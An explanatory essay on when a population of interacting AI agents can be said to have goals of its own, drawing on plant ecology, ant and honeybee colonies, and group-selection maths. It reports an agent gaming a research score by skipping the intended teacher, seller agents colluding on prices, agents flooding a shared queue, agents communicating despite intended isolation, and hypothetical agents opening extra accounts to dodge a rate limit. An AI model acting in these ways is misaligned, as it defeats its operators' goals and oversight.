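# When does a population of interacting AI agents have goals of its own?

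## Populations of AI agents, and what it means for a system to have a goal

An AI agent is a computer program, now usually built around a large language model, that carries out a task by taking actions such as searching files, running code, sending messages or buying things. Developers increasingly run agents in groups, and agents that belong to different people meet in shared software projects and markets. These groups sometimes produce results that nobody asked any member to produce. Such a group might have a goal of its own, or the results might be side effects of what its members do. Biologists have long asked which is true of ant colonies, environmental ethicists of forests and lakes, and philosophers of companies and courts. The question became pressing for AI in July 2026, when about 1,200 OpenAI agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, although the company had meant to isolate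 them from one another (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

### Agents, instances and populations

An agent, in the strict sense used here, is a system that has aims and some picture of its surroundings, and uses that picture to pursue those aims. *Agency in Humans and AI* (Chai and Railton, 2025) breaks this down into seven capacities: representing its surroundings, having goals, attaching expected values to the available actions, choosing among them, planning, learning when things turn out differently than expected, and doing all this more or less without outside control. Each capacity comes in degrees. A sponge larva that swims toward light and a robotic vacuum cleaner that learns the map of a room are both low-grade agents. A grain of sand carried by a current is not an agent, even if it happens to follow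 the same path as the larva.

An instance is one running copy of an AI model, with its own instructions and working memory. A company can run thousands of instances of one model at once, and they all start with the same abilities and habits. According to Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), three things distinguish one agent from another: the underlying model, the context (roughly, the text the model is given, including a record of what the agent has done so far) and the scaffolding (the software that feeds the model its inputs and carries out its actions). Agents tend to behave similarly when they share all three.

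A population is a set of AI agents that affect one another, whether or not anyone designed them as a team. The term is broader than the engineering term "multi-agent system", which *Agentic AI and Multiagentic* (2025) defines as a collection of autonomous agents in a common environment that may cooperate or compete. The paper adds that these agents need mechanisms for communication and coordination. Agents in a population don't need such mechanisms, so two agents that slow each other down by using the same server count as a population.

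### A pipeline, a forum and a market

A pipeline is a designed arrangement in which agents pass work along fixed steps, often under a coordinating agent that splits up a job, hands out the pieces and combines the results. Anthropic's *Multiagent orchestration*, a guide for developers, describes an "engineering lead" that sends code to a reviewer and asks a third agent to write tests. The agents share files, but each keeps its own conversation history. The lead can also hand work to copies of itself. In a stricter variant, the lead writes a program that runs many agents in phases and passes results between them without the lead's involvement. According to Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026), Netflix uses a coordinated arrangement of this general kind to read the logs of hundreds of software builds and find recurring faults.

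Copies of one model that share a forum need much less design. In one experiment, Anthropic gave 45 agents the same prompt and a virtual machine each, and asked them to find security flaws in 15 open-source software projects. The agents could post to a common forum and reviewed one another's findings, and a separate agent decided which findings were valid and new. Nobody assigned the agents to parts of the code. They built their own tools and specialised in particular kinds of flaw. The strongest group found 266 flaws. A conventional run, with independent agents each pointed at a fixed portion of the code, found 21 with about a quarter of the computation. These totals overstate the forum's advantage, because roughly half of its finds lay outside the directories that the independent agents were told to search, and inside those directories the two methods used about the same amount of computation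 per flaw. Still, only 12 flaws appeared on both lists, so the forum group was searching in a different way, which no person had planned.

A market brings together agents with different owners. For Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 employees told an AI interviewer what they wanted to sell and buy, and each then got an agent with a budget of $100. The agents posted offers, haggled and closed 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, without any human approval. The agents' aims conflict, because the seller's agent tries to get a high price for a snowboard and the buyer's agent a low one. A market can still show regularities, such as a going price, that no participant set out to create.

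### Two marks of a goal

Accounts of what it means for a system to have a goal usually start from two signs, persistence and plasticity, which Lee and McShea (2020), in *Operationalizing Goal Directedness*, take from the twentieth-century theorists Gerd Sommerhoff and Ernest Nagel. Persistence is the tendency to return to a course toward some outcome after a disturbance. Plasticity is the ability to reach that outcome from different starting points, and so by different routes. A homing torpedo has both. If the noise of passing whales draws it off course, it turns back toward the target ship once they have gone, and it finds the ship whether it starts from the south or from the west.

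Lee and McShea propose ways to measure persistence and plasticity. They measure persistence by how much likelier than chance a system is to move toward the goal after something has displaced it. They measure plasticity by how much more the system's path lengthens than a straight path would as the starting point moves farther from the goal. They don't use whether the system reaches the goal at all, because a point wandering at random on a line or an open plane will eventually reach any given spot. They applied the measures to bacteria swimming up a chemical gradient and to a person following a heat gradient, and concluded that persistence and plasticity are partly independent and that goal-directedness is a matter of degree. They also decline to set a threshold above which a system counts as goal-directed. For a population of agents, it therefore makes sense to ask how strongly it is directed,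 and toward which outcome, before asking whether it has a goal.

A thermostat that controls heating and cooling is an example of a system with these marks. If someone opens a window in winter, the room cools, the heating comes on, and the temperature climbs back to the setting. On a hot day, cooling brings the temperature down to the same setting. Lee and McShea accept this as goal-directed behaviour, with the room's temperature as the thing that moves. The goal is minimal, but the device does contain something that detects the difference between the actual and set temperatures and acts to reduce it.

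A marble in a bowl rolls back to the bottom when flicked, and it gets there from any point on the side. It therefore passes both tests, though hardly anyone would say that it has a goal. Philosophers call this the problem of overbreadth. Nagel addressed it by requiring that when a disturbance changes some parts of a goal-directed system, other parts respond in a way that corrects for the change. The torpedo's rudder responds to its sensors, whereas the marble has no parts that respond to each other. The biologist Ernst Mayr similarly required an internal program. Such requirements can also exclude too much. If having a goal means correcting course by signals from the goal, then a knight looking for the Holy Grail has no goal, because the Grail does not exist and cannot send signals. Lee and McShea report no consensus on a definition, but requiring an internal mechanism does exclude the marble.

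A population of AI agents can also reach the same outcome repeatedly without having it as a goal. In a writing workshop that Anthropic ran, multiple agents in multiple runs titled their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission", though nobody had suggested a subject. There is no sign that the group steered agents who chose other titles toward this one. The agents share a model, which explains the convergence much as the shape of a bowl explains where a marble ends up.

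A foraging ant colony is a harder case. In many species, foragers lay a scent trail on the way home from food, other ants follow and strengthen it, and the scent on unused trails fades. If the trail is blocked, a new one forms around the obstacle. If the food is removed, the ants move to another source. The colony passes both tests and also Nagel's stricter one, since the ants respond to each other's scent in ways that restore the supply of food, and no single ant needs to know how much food the colony has. This doesn't settle whether the colony literally has the goal of feeding itself. *Goal attributions in biology* sets out three possibilities for statements that attribute goals to biological systems: they are literally true, they are a human bias that science should drop, or they are a useful way of thinking that need not be true.

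A by-product, unlike a goal, is a regular effect of what a system's parts do that nothing in the system works to bring about. Ants loosen the soil when they dig nests, but nothing in the colony tracks how loose the soil is or makes the ants dig more when it becomes too firm for plants. Anthropic saw a by-product among AI agents when it asked them to manage job queues on a system with limited capacity. With no other way to coordinate, each agent set up programs that requested a slot up to 30 times a second, and in one run 2.4 million requests led to 117 accepted jobs. The huge number of requests was a predictable result of how the agents behaved, but it helped none of them.

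### The operator's goal, a shared aim and a goal of the whole

People who talk about what a group of agents "wants" may have any of three things in mind.

One is the goal that the operator set. Chai and Railton observe that, for now, the humans who run AI systems specify most of the systems' goals, and the systems themselves work out mostly sub-goals and plans. In a pipeline, most members may not even share the operator's goal. The developer in Anthropic's example presumably wants working software, but one of the subordinate agents is told only to write unit tests. It could do that faithfully while the project failed.

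A shared aim is a goal that each member holds for itself. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes nine copies of one Claude model that researched how to train a strong AI model with a much weaker one as its teacher. Each copy tried to raise the same score, which measured how much of the strong model's potential the training brought out, and they exchanged findings and code on a forum. They reached 0.97 on a scale where 1 is the ideal, against 0.23 for two human researchers. Each copy would still have its aim if the other eight were removed, so there is no need to attribute a further goal to the group. The same experiment shows that a shared aim can differ from the operator's goal. Anthropic wanted better ways for weak overseers to supervise strong models, but one copy noticed that the most common answer to a maths problem was usually right, so it skipped the teacher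 and had the strong model choose that answer. This raised the score without improving supervision, and Anthropic disqualified the entry.

A goal of the whole would be an outcome that the group itself steers toward, whether or not any member aims for it. Chai and Railton allow that an organised group may consist of agents and also be an agent itself. A possible example among AI systems comes from a pricing game in which Anthropic placed between three and eight sellers, each trying to maximise its own profit. Given a private channel, the sellers had explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When Anthropic removed every direct channel, they used the public listings to match each other's prices to the penny. Reaching coordinated prices by a second route when the first was closed looks much like plasticity in the market as a whole. But each seller's pursuit of profit may be enough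 to explain both results, in which case the coordinated price is something each seller found useful and the market has no goal of its own. Much of the disagreement over collective goals is about whether a goal of the whole explains anything more when the members' own goals already explain the outcome.

### Why the question came up in ecology first

Conservationists were asking whether a system can be harmed or helped apart from its members decades before anyone built a population of AI agents. If a factory poisons a lake and kills the fish, is the lake also worse off? Does a forest gain anything that its trees and birds do not when a park authority shoots deer so that it can regrow? The answers affect what people owe to such places, and whether a healthy forest can justify killing healthy animals. Individualists hold that only the creatures count, while holists extend moral concern to the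 natural system. *Consider the Xenobot*, an essay on the moral standing of intelligent machines, recounts the qualifications for moral concern that holists have proposed, which include being alive, merely existing and, most relevant here, "genuine goal-directedness".

Holists can also argue their side without appealing to goals. *How Ecological Collectives Are Morally Considerable* builds on David Hume's theory of moral feeling, as later developed by Charles Darwin and the conservationist Aldo Leopold. It adds that a human body, with all its microbes, is itself an ecological collective. But anyone who bases a lake's moral standing on its goals has to show that it has one, and that its return to clear water after a storm is more than the sum of what the algae, fish and mud each do separately.

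One distinction from that debate, between ecosystems and superorganisms, also applies to AI. An ecosystem is a collection of organisms of many species, together with the soil, air and water they live in, and its members compete and eat each other. A superorganism is a group, such as an ant colony, whose members work together as the parts of one organism do. Evidence that a colony has goals is therefore not evidence that a forest has them. A market of agents with rival owners is more like a forest, while a pipeline is more like a colony, though an engineer made its parts fit together. It is hard to say which of the two the forum of identical copies is more like.

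Having goals also differs from having interests. A system has interests, or a good of its own, if things can go well or badly for it. A thermostat has a goal in the thin sense, but few people would say it is harmed when a window stays open, so inferring interests from goals requires a further argument. People who oversee AI systems often don't need to settle whether a system has interests. If a population kept returning to some outcome after its operators corrected it, they would have a problem even if nothing were good or bad for the population.

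### Five views

Philosophers, biologists and computer scientists have given five main answers to the question of when a whole has goals. The most sceptical is that the apparent goals of a whole are by-products of its members pursuing their own ends. The second is that a group acquires goals through natural selection or a similar process, when whole groups compete and survive or disappear as units. The third is that a whole that maintains itself has a good of its own, whatever its history. The fourth, which the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit developed, is that a group is an agent if it has states that represent the world, states that motivate it and a capacity to process both. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026), summarising their theory, notes that the members of such a group "may lack shared beliefs or desires". The fifth is that a group has a goal when assuming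 that it has one helps an observer predict what it will do.

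## The view that a whole's apparent goals are by-products of its members

The case for this sceptical view comes from plant ecology, where botanists debated for much of the twentieth century whether a forest develops the way an animal does.

### Clements and Gleason

The American botanist Frederic Clements wrote in *Plant Succession* (1916) that a plant formation, the vegetation that suits a region's climate, "arises, grows, matures and dies" as an organism. His main evidence was succession, the process by which one set of plants replaces another. For example, a pond fills with silt and becomes a marsh, then a thicket, then a forest. According to Nicolson's *Community concepts in plant ecology* (2013), Clements expected all the vegetation in a region to reach one final type, the climax, if the climate stayed constant for long enough. He treated the earlier stages as immature forms of the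 organism. If Clements was right, a forested region has both marks of a goal, since its vegetation reaches the same final type from many starting points and returns to it after a fire.

Gleason (1926), in *The Individualistic Concept of the Plant Association*, instead explained vegetation by what happens to individual seeds. Most seeds land near the parent plant and a few travel far. A seed germinates wherever it finds enough light, moisture and warmth, and neighbouring plants affect it only by changing those conditions, for example by casting shade. The plants in any place are therefore the ones whose seeds happened to arrive and could survive there. Gleason concluded that a plant association (a recognisable community of plants) is "not an organism, scarcely even a vegetational unit, but merely a coincidence".

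Gleason asked readers to imagine some newly dug ponds in farmland, all with the same soil and weather. Wind and birds bring different seeds to each, so within a few years one is full of cattails and another of bulrushes. As they silt up, one may turn into a willow thicket and another into a grassy meadow, depending on which seeds arrive at the right moment. Clements could have replied that thicket and meadow are both immature and will end as the same forest, which is hard to check within a human lifetime. Gleason's observations along the Mississippi are harder to answer. Each mile of floodplain forest looks just like the next, but over several hundred miles almost all the species change. There is no place where one community stops and another begins, whereas organisms usually have clearer edges.

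Gleason also described a case that looks like healing. After loggers cut down a beech and maple forest in northern Michigan and fires destroy most of what is left, fireweed, raspberries and elder take over for a few years, until young hardwoods grow taller than them and the forest returns. But Gleason pointed out that the shrubs might last much longer if loggers had also cut all the forest close enough to supply seeds. The clearing recovers because nearby beeches and maples are reproducing, which they would do even without a clearing to fill.

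Most ecologists did not accept Gleason's view at first. According to Nicolson, nearly all of them agreed with Clements that plant communities were real units with boundaries, although many doubted that these units were organisms. Gleason's view gained support after the Second World War, when John Curtis and Robert Whittaker studied how vegetation changes gradually from place to place. The idea of an organised whole survived in the study of ecosystems. As late as 1977 Eugene Odum wrote of a "holistic strategy for ecosystem development", while the British ecologist John Harper objected that natural selection among individuals leaves little room for ecosystems to evolve toward stability. More recent work has emphasised how unstable ecosystems are. Nicolson concludes that ecologists never wholly resolved the dispute.

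Few ecologists now defend the idea that a forest is an organism, but "coincidence" is the wrong word for it too. *Doubts about integrity and stability of ecosystems*, itself sceptical, says that ecosystems are "not mere jumbles of self-sufficient individuals", because species depend on and adapt to one another. The sceptical view of goals is compatible with all of this, since members of a group can affect each other a great deal without the group aiming at anything.

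### Cahen's argument

The philosopher Harley Cahen turned this ecological work into an argument about goals in "Against the Moral Considerability of Ecosystems" (1988). Gleason had doubted that plant communities reliably develop toward one state, but Cahen's argument works even if they do.

The argument for this view starts by granting that goals can matter morally. Many environmental ethicists think that we owe something to plants, which feel nothing, because plants persistently pursue goals such as growing and reproducing. McShane (2014), in *Individualist Biocentrism vs. Holism Revisited*, traces the reasoning to Kenneth Goodpaster, who quoted Mark Lipsey's comparison of pleasure to applause. Pleasure signals to an animal that it has done something good for itself, but the good lies in what it has done, and a plant can do what is good for it without feeling pleasure. If so, plants have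 interests because they have goals.

By-products don't give rise to interests in this way. A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise, but the animal would lose nothing if its heart pumped just as well in silence. So anyone who argues from an ecosystem's stability to its interests first has to show that the stability is like the pumping rather than a by-product like the noise.

McShane says that philosophers on Cahen's side of the debate usually draw this line using Larry Wright's account of biological functions. On that account, a trait has the function of producing an effect if the trait is there because it produces that effect, and the effect is a result of the trait being there. Animals have hearts because their ancestors' hearts pumped blood and so helped them survive, so pumping meets both conditions. The thumping sound meets only the second, because hearts cause it but it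 isn't why animals have them. On this view, an organism's goals are to fulfil its functions.

Cahen argues that ecosystem stability is a by-product. An example from *Doubts about integrity and stability of ecosystems* shows why, although it appears there as evidence that ecosystems can be stable. On islands where hurricanes are common, a dominant tree species may evolve a thicker trunk and grow close to the ground, which makes the whole ecosystem more resistant to storms. The trees have thick trunks because thick-trunked trees survived hurricanes and left more offspring. Other plants and animals benefit too, but that doesn't explain why the trunks are thick.

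A forest does not acquire goals simply because its members have them. It does not strive for light, for example, even if every tree in it does. Newman makes a parallel point about value in *Intrinsic Value and Its Commitments*, arguing that an ecosystem is not necessarily valuable in itself even if every plant and animal in it is.

Cahen allows that stability could be a real goal of communities if natural selection acted on whole communities, keeping stable ones and discarding others, because stability could then explain why their members have the traits they have. Mainstream biology gave this idea little support when he wrote. McShane reports that the usual objection is that ecosystems don't reproduce, so no ecosystem can leave more offspring than another. Cahen's conclusion would therefore have to change if biologists found that selection on communities was common.

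George Williams's *Adaptation and Natural Selection* (1966) gives the best-known illustration of the difference between a group that is itself adapted and a group that benefits from its members' adaptations. Fast deer escape from bears more often than slow ones, so over many generations the deer become fast and the herd loses few members. This is a herd of fleet deer, and selection among individual deer explains all of it. A fleet herd of deer would itself be adapted for escape, which would need some organisation. For example, deer with good hearing might stand guard, and the fastest might lure the bear away from the others. Selection among individuals would tend to remove deer that took such risks for the rest. ProSocial World's *Williams Rule and Its Relevance for Positive Change Efforts* credits Williams's book with making biologists appreciate that adaptations above the level of the individual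 need special conditions. Selection favours whatever does better than its neighbours, and traits that achieve this are often bad for the group.

### Does the argument prove too much?

If a forest has no goals because the behaviour of its trees explains everything it does, then a maple seems to have no goals either, because the behaviour of its cells explains everything the maple does. By the same reasoning, animals and people would have no goals, so the argument cannot be used to tell goals from by-products.

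The sceptic answers that it matters why the parts behave as they do. When light falls on a young stem from one side, the cells on the shaded side lengthen more and the stem bends toward the light. Cells do this because plants whose stems bent this way caught more light and left more offspring, so the explanation depends on a benefit to the whole plant. Some cells get no benefit themselves, such as those that die in forming the vessels that carry water through a maple's wood. Maples, by contrast, drop seeds in clearings because their ancestors did so and had descendants, not because forests with such maples did better than other forests.

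I think this answer works for the maple and the forest, which are very different, but cases in between are less clear. McShane argues that organisms are much more like ecosystems than this answer suggests, because bacteria do so much of the body's work.

Another difficulty is that if goals required a history of natural selection, a thermostat could not have even the minimal goal of keeping a room warm. To cover AI, the sceptic has to widen the requirement to include design and training. An engineer puts a switch in a thermostat because of how it affects the room's temperature, and developers could likewise train a team of agents by rewarding all of them for the team's result. In both cases the parts behave as they do because of an outcome for the whole.

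Widening the requirement makes it harder to argue from goals to interests. According to a review of his book *The Death of the Ethic of Life* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, John Basl argues that if a history of selection is enough to give plants a welfare, it also gives one to many things that nobody would want to grant moral status. This challenges Cahen's starting point, that goals can ground interests. It doesn't affect the distinction between goals and by-products, which is what someone watching a population of AI agents needs.

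### A queue that seems to want congestion

Suppose 50 agents with separate tasks share a server that can run 100 jobs a minute. Each agent submits about one job a minute, so the server is only half busy. Each agent also has a sensible instruction to resubmit any job that has not come back after ten seconds. The server can't recognise duplicates, so it runs every copy.

One day the server hangs for five minutes. Soon all 50 agents are waiting, and each resubmits its request every ten seconds, so together they send 300 requests a minute. When the server recovers, it has more than 1,000 requests to work through, which will take over ten minutes. The agents keep resubmitting while they wait. Because the server completes only 100 requests a minute, the queue grows by about 200 a minute, although the original fault is gone.

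The operator's first attempts to fix this fail. When the queue reaches 2,000, she deletes half of it, and five minutes later it is back to 2,000. She doubles the server's capacity to 200 requests a minute, but 300 are still arriving, so the queue keeps growing. A burst of unusually large jobs could have started the same congestion without any fault in the server. To the operator, it may well look as if the system wants to be congested, because it seems to return to congestion after a disturbance and can get there by more than one route.

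Yet congestion is in no agent's interest, since it delays all of them. The agents resubmit jobs because this usually works when a failure is brief, and their developers told them to resubmit for the same reason. Congestion results from that instruction but does not explain why the agents were given it, so it fails Wright's first condition, as the thump of a heart does. The agents that Anthropic gave a crowded job queue had a similar problem.

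Operators often do not know why agents behave as they do, especially when the behaviour comes from training. They can still find out by changing something and watching what happens.

| What the operator does | What happens if congestion is a by-product | What happens if the group aims at congestion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Deletes half of the queue | Agents submit at the same rate as before | Agents submit faster until the queue is long again |
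| Limits each agent to one request a minute, including retries | The queue shrinks by 50 a minute (at the original capacity) and stays short | Agents fill it in some other way, such as by submitting larger jobs |
| Gives the agents a second server that returns results at once | Agents switch to it and the old queue empties | Some agents keep sending jobs to the old server |
| Reads the agents' logs | Agents keep track of their own jobs | Agents keep track of the queue's length and act on it |

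The first row shows that the apparent recovery was partly an illusion. The queue grew by 200 a minute both before and after the deletion, so the operator only set it back by five minutes, and nothing responded to the loss. The queue also doesn't settle at 2,000. The Nature Institute's *Goal-Directed Activity in Life* states that goal-directed activity normally stops when it reaches its goal. For example, a rat stops eating when it has eaten enough, and cells stop multiplying once a wound has healed. These agents don't slow down at any queue length. This is only weak evidence that the group has no goal, because a group whose goal was the longest possible queue wouldn't slow down either.

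The limit on requests can mislead in the other direction. Agents that want their own jobs done might get around it by opening extra accounts, which would refill the queue. The group would then appear to be defending a goal, even though each agent was only trying to finish its own jobs. The second server is the best test of the four because it lets every agent finish its work without congestion. If agents still kept the old queue full, their tasks would no longer explain the full queue.

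Even then, the operator would need to check whether the goal belonged to the group. One agent might be flooding the queue to keep a competitor out, in which case congestion would be that agent's goal alone. If several agents divided up the work of keeping the queue full, and others took over when she removed one of them, the population would be closer to Williams's fleet herd. On the sceptical view, a population of AI agents has a goal of its own only if its members act as they do because of the outcome this produces for the population, and would keep restoring that outcome when their own tasks gave them no reason to.

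## The view that a group gets goals when selection acts on the group

Cahen allowed that a community could have a real goal if natural selection acted on whole communities. Many biologists think that colonies of ants, termites and honeybees meet a condition like this. These biologists can agree with the sceptic about the difference between a goal and a by-product, and disagree only about how often groups have goals. If they are right, the way to tell whether a population of AI agents has a goal is to check whether anything in its history kept or discarded whole groups because of what those groups achieved.

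### Why biologists call some colonies superorganisms

In his 1910 lecture *The Ant-Colony as an Organism*, the American entomologist William Morton Wheeler argued that an ant colony is literally an organism. He defined an organism as a coordinated system of activities that obtains food, produces other systems like itself, and protects itself and its offspring. A colony does all of this. The queen and the young winged ants that leave to breed correspond to an animal's reproductive cells, and the sterile workers to the rest of its body. A colony can last thirty or forty years, although its workers live for four at most. Some queens take over the nest of another species and have its workers raise their young, so for a while the colony has the reproductive cells of one species and the body of another.

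Wheeler found such resemblances in too many places. He also counted human societies and ecological communities as organisms, much as Clements did with vegetation a few years later. After Williams's 1966 book, most evolutionary biologists dropped the idea and explained social behaviour by its benefits to individuals or their genes.

The biologist David Sloan Wilson and the philosopher Elliott Sober brought it back in "Reviving the Superorganism" (1989). Genes compete inside an animal too. Some mice, for example, carry a stretch of DNA that gets into far more than half of a male's sperm, at the expense of the version on the matching chromosome. Biologists still treat the mouse as one unit, because such genes are rare and most genes can spread only if the mouse breeds. Wilson and Sober argue that consistency requires treating groups the same way. If the members of a group can spread their genes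 mainly by helping the group do well, the group is an organism in the same sense as the mouse. This also helps distinguish the maple from the forest, because a maple's cells pass on their genes through the tree's seeds and pollen, while each tree in a forest has seeds of its own.

Queller and Strassmann (2016), in *Problems of multi-species organisms*, define an organism as a unit whose parts cooperate a great deal and conflict very little. A malaria parasite and its host affect each other's bodies in many ways, but they aren't one organism because each works against the other. A honeybee colony is an organism by this definition because its workers forage for the colony, defend it, and police one another by eating eggs that other workers lay. Gut microbes help digest an animal's food, but they rarely pass from parent to offspring with their host, and little keeps their competition in check.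 An animal and its microbes therefore don't meet the definition, even though, as McShane points out, bacteria do much of the body's work.

In their earlier *Beyond society* (2009), Queller and Strassmann conclude that the parts of an organism need not touch, be close relatives or belong to the same species. A group of AI agents could therefore qualify as an organism even if its members ran on distant servers and used different models.

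Even insect colonies have internal conflict. Bourke (2023), in *Conflict and conflict resolution in the major transitions*, gives the example of conflict over replacing the founding queen, and argues that colonies could become stable units only because something limited such conflicts. Researchers disagree about how much conflict a group can have and still count as an organism. Queller and Strassmann treat being an organism as a matter of degree, but *Contextual organismality* also describes a stricter standard, under which a group counts only when selection between groups has eliminated selection within them.

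### A decision that no single bee makes

Honeybees looking for a nest provide some of the best evidence that a colony can steer toward an outcome. A queen and about half the workers leave a crowded hive and gather on a branch, and then several hundred scouts search for a hollow tree. Most of the bees never visit a site and most scouts visit only one, according to *How Approaches to Animal Swarm Intelligence Can Improve the Study*, so few bees can compare two sites.

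A scout that finds a suitable hole returns and performs a waggle dance, a repeated run whose angle and length show other scouts where to fly. *Group Decision Making in Honey Bee Swarms* (American Scientist, 2006), by the biologist Thomas Seeley and his colleagues, draws on a decade of experiments to explain how these dances produce a choice. A scout's first dance may have 100 circuits or more for an excellent site, but only about a dozen for a mediocre one. After each return visit to the site, she dances about 15 fewer circuits, until she stops. A scout that starts at 90 circuits therefore performs 315 in all, while one that starts at 30 performs 45, so a threefold difference in the first dance becomes a sevenfold difference in the total. The scouts she recruits dance too, which widens the gap further.

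Seeley and Buhrman (2001) tested how well this works by taking five swarms to an almost treeless island off Maine and offering each one five nest boxes. One box held 40 litres, which bees like, and the others held 15 litres, which bees will accept if they find nothing better. Four of the five swarms chose the large box. Swarms choosing at random would do that well less than 1% of the time. In one trial the scouts found a small box almost four hours before the large one, and the swarm still chose the large one. In the trial that failed, the scouts that had visited the large box hardly danced, and nobody knows why.

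Seeley and Buhrman also changed one of the options while a swarm was choosing between two boxes. The swarm clearly preferred the larger box, so they made its entrance wider than bees like. Scouts abandoned that box, more scouts gathered at the smaller one, and within an hour the swarm took off toward it. The scouts' response got the swarm the best home still available, whereas the agents in the congested queue did not respond when the operator deleted half the queue.

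A honeybee swarm could get stuck choosing between two equally good nest sites. Seeley et al. (2011) gave swarms two identical boxes and marked the scouts at each with a different colour of paint. Scouts advertise a site by dancing. Other scouts sometimes butt a dancer with their heads while making a brief vibration, and a dancer that receives enough of these stop signals quits. While the swarms were still choosing, the dancers received 213 stop signals from scouts that had visited the other box and only 24 from scouts that had visited their own. In the researchers' mathematical model, a tie could last indefinitely if scouts sent too few stop signals or aimed them at all dancers alike. With enough signals aimed at dancers for the other site, the swarm chose one site. The researchers compare this to models of the brain in which groups of neurons that favour different options inhibit each other.

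Seeley and Visscher (2003), in *Choosing a home*, watched four swarms and found that the bees began preparing to fly once 10 to 15 or more scouts were at one box together, even if others were still dancing for a different site. The scouts then return and make a piping sound, which prompts the other bees to warm up their flight muscles. If this quorum triggers the preparations, spreading the scouts out should delay the swarm. Seeley's team tested this by putting five good boxes side by side instead of one. The four swarms they tested took 442 minutes on average to leave, against 196 minutes with a single box. In a computer model, a larger quorum led to slower but better choices.

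The selection view explains why this is more than a by-product of dancing. Workers have few or no offspring, so a scout gets little evolutionary benefit from dancing longer for a bigger hole unless her colony does well. Scouts probably dance this way because colonies whose scouts did so found better homes and produced more new colonies. Seeley and Buhrman acknowledge that they assumed the bees' preferences are good for them and did not measure how colonies fared in each kind of box. If the assumption is right, the scouts' behaviour meets the sceptic's requirement, because its effect on the whole colony explains why they do it.

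### Selection between groups and within them

Helping usually costs the helper something, so selection within a group tends to work against it. An equation that the American scientist George Price published in 1970, and extended to groups in 1972, weighs this loss against the advantage of belonging to a helpful group. For groups of equal size, it can be written as:

w̄ Δp̄ = Cov(W, p) + E(W Δp)

Here p is the share of helpers in a group, W is the average payoff of its members, and Δp is the change in the share of helpers within the group from one generation to the next. On the left, w̄ is the average payoff in the whole population and Δp̄ is the change in its share of helpers. The covariance, Cov(W, p), represents selection between groups and is positive if groups with more helpers have higher average payoffs. The last term, the average of W times Δp across the groups, represents selection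 within groups.

In one example, there are two teams of ten, one with eight helpers and the other with two. Each member's number of offspring is 1 plus twice its team's share of helpers, minus 0.4 if the member is a helper. Offspring are the same type as their parent.

| | Team with 8 helpers | Team with 2 helpers | Both teams |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Payoff of a helper | 2.2 | 1.0 | |
| Payoff of a non-helper | 2.6 | 1.4 | |
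| Total offspring | 22.8 | 13.2 | 36.0 |
| Offspring who are helpers | 17.6 | 2.0 | 19.6 |
| Share of helpers before | 80% | 20% | 50% |
| Share of helpers after | 77% | 15% | 54% |

The helpers' share falls within both teams, because a non-helper always gets 0.4 more than a helper on the same team. Their share of the whole population still rises, because the team with more helpers has over 70% more offspring. The teams' average payoffs are 2.28 and 1.32, which makes the covariance 0.144. The term for selection within teams is −0.064. The sum of the two terms is 0.080, and dividing it by the average payoff of 1.8 gives an increase of 4.4 percentage points, with selection between teams adding 8 points and selection within them subtracting 3.6.

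This only works if the teams differ. With five helpers in each team, the covariance would be zero and the share of helpers would fall from 50% to 44%. The gain is also temporary if the teams never mix. The share of helpers keeps falling within each team, and once nearly everyone descends from the more helpful team, it falls in the whole population too. For helping to last, new groups have to keep forming in a way that puts helpers together. Family groups do this, including honeybee colonies, whose workers are mostly daughters of one queen.

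Many biologists prefer to say that workers in an insect colony spread their own genes by helping relatives, which is how Queller and Strassmann explain sterile workers. Wilson and Sober reply that kinship and group selection are two ways of describing the same process and should lead to the same conclusions about what evolves. If so, describing the process in terms of kinship doesn't make the colony any less of a unit.

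The equation can also mislead, because the covariance can be positive even when selection acts only on individuals. Suppose that running fast adds 1 to a deer's own payoff and does nothing for other deer. If one herd has eight fast deer out of ten and another has two, the first herd does better on average and the covariance is positive, but selection on individuals explains the whole difference, as in Williams's herd of fleet deer. The philosopher Samir Okasha calls such cases cross-level by-products. One way to detect them is to compare members of the same type in different groups. A fast deer does equally well in either herd, while a non-helper gets 2.6 in the helpful team and only 1.4 in the other, so the non-helper's payoff depends on which team it belongs to.

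### Breeding groups on purpose

The geneticist William Muir bred laying hens by keeping or rejecting whole cages of related birds according to how the cage as a whole performed (*Group Selection for Adaptation to Multiple-Hen Cages*, 1996). Breeders usually pick the hens that lay the most eggs, but in a shared cage these may be aggressive birds that injure the others. Under Muir's method, annual mortality fell from 68% to about 9% within a few generations, and hens laid far more eggs on average, largely because they lived longer.

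Ecosystems, unlike hens, don't reproduce, so in *Artificial Ecosystem Selection*, Swenson, Wilson and Elias (2000) copied them by hand. They added a little living soil and its microbes to pots of sterile soil and grew thale cress, a small weed, in each pot. They then used soil from the pots with the heaviest plants to start a new set of pots, and soil from the pots with the lightest plants to start another. The seeds came from the same stock every time, so only the soil community could change. Over 16 generations, the two lines of soil came to support plants of different weights. The researchers also successfully selected small aquatic ecosystems for higher or lower acidity. Each ecosystem began with thousands of species, and the method worked without anyone knowing which of them mattered.

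Later work has made these results look less secure. *Artificially Selecting Bacterial Communities Using Propagule Strategies* (Chang and colleagues, 2020) reports two experiments in which selected communities did better than randomly picked ones. In one experiment, this was because the randomly picked communities got worse. In the other, the improvement stopped once descendants of the best starting community had taken over, so selection had found a good existing community without producing a better one. *Simulations Reveal Challenges to Artificial Community Selection* (Xie, Yuan and Shou, 2019) suggests that progress is hard because microbes that contribute nothing can outgrow those that do the useful work, and because chance differences in which microbes end up in a new community can hide the qualities the experimenter is selecting for.

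Selection on ecosystems is therefore possible, but it seems to need someone to copy the ecosystems and limit competition within them. Nobody does this for a wild forest, so these experiments give little reason to think that forests have goals.

They also do not show that the selected pots had a goal, because selection on a group can give it useful traits without making it goal-directed. Soil that supports heavy plants may do so simply because it contains certain bacteria. Nobody showed that the soil community would restore the plants' growth after a disturbance, the way the scouts found the swarm another home when the first one got worse. Similarly, Muir's hens stopped killing each other but, as far as anyone knows, did not work together to keep up the number of eggs.

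### Training a team of AI agents

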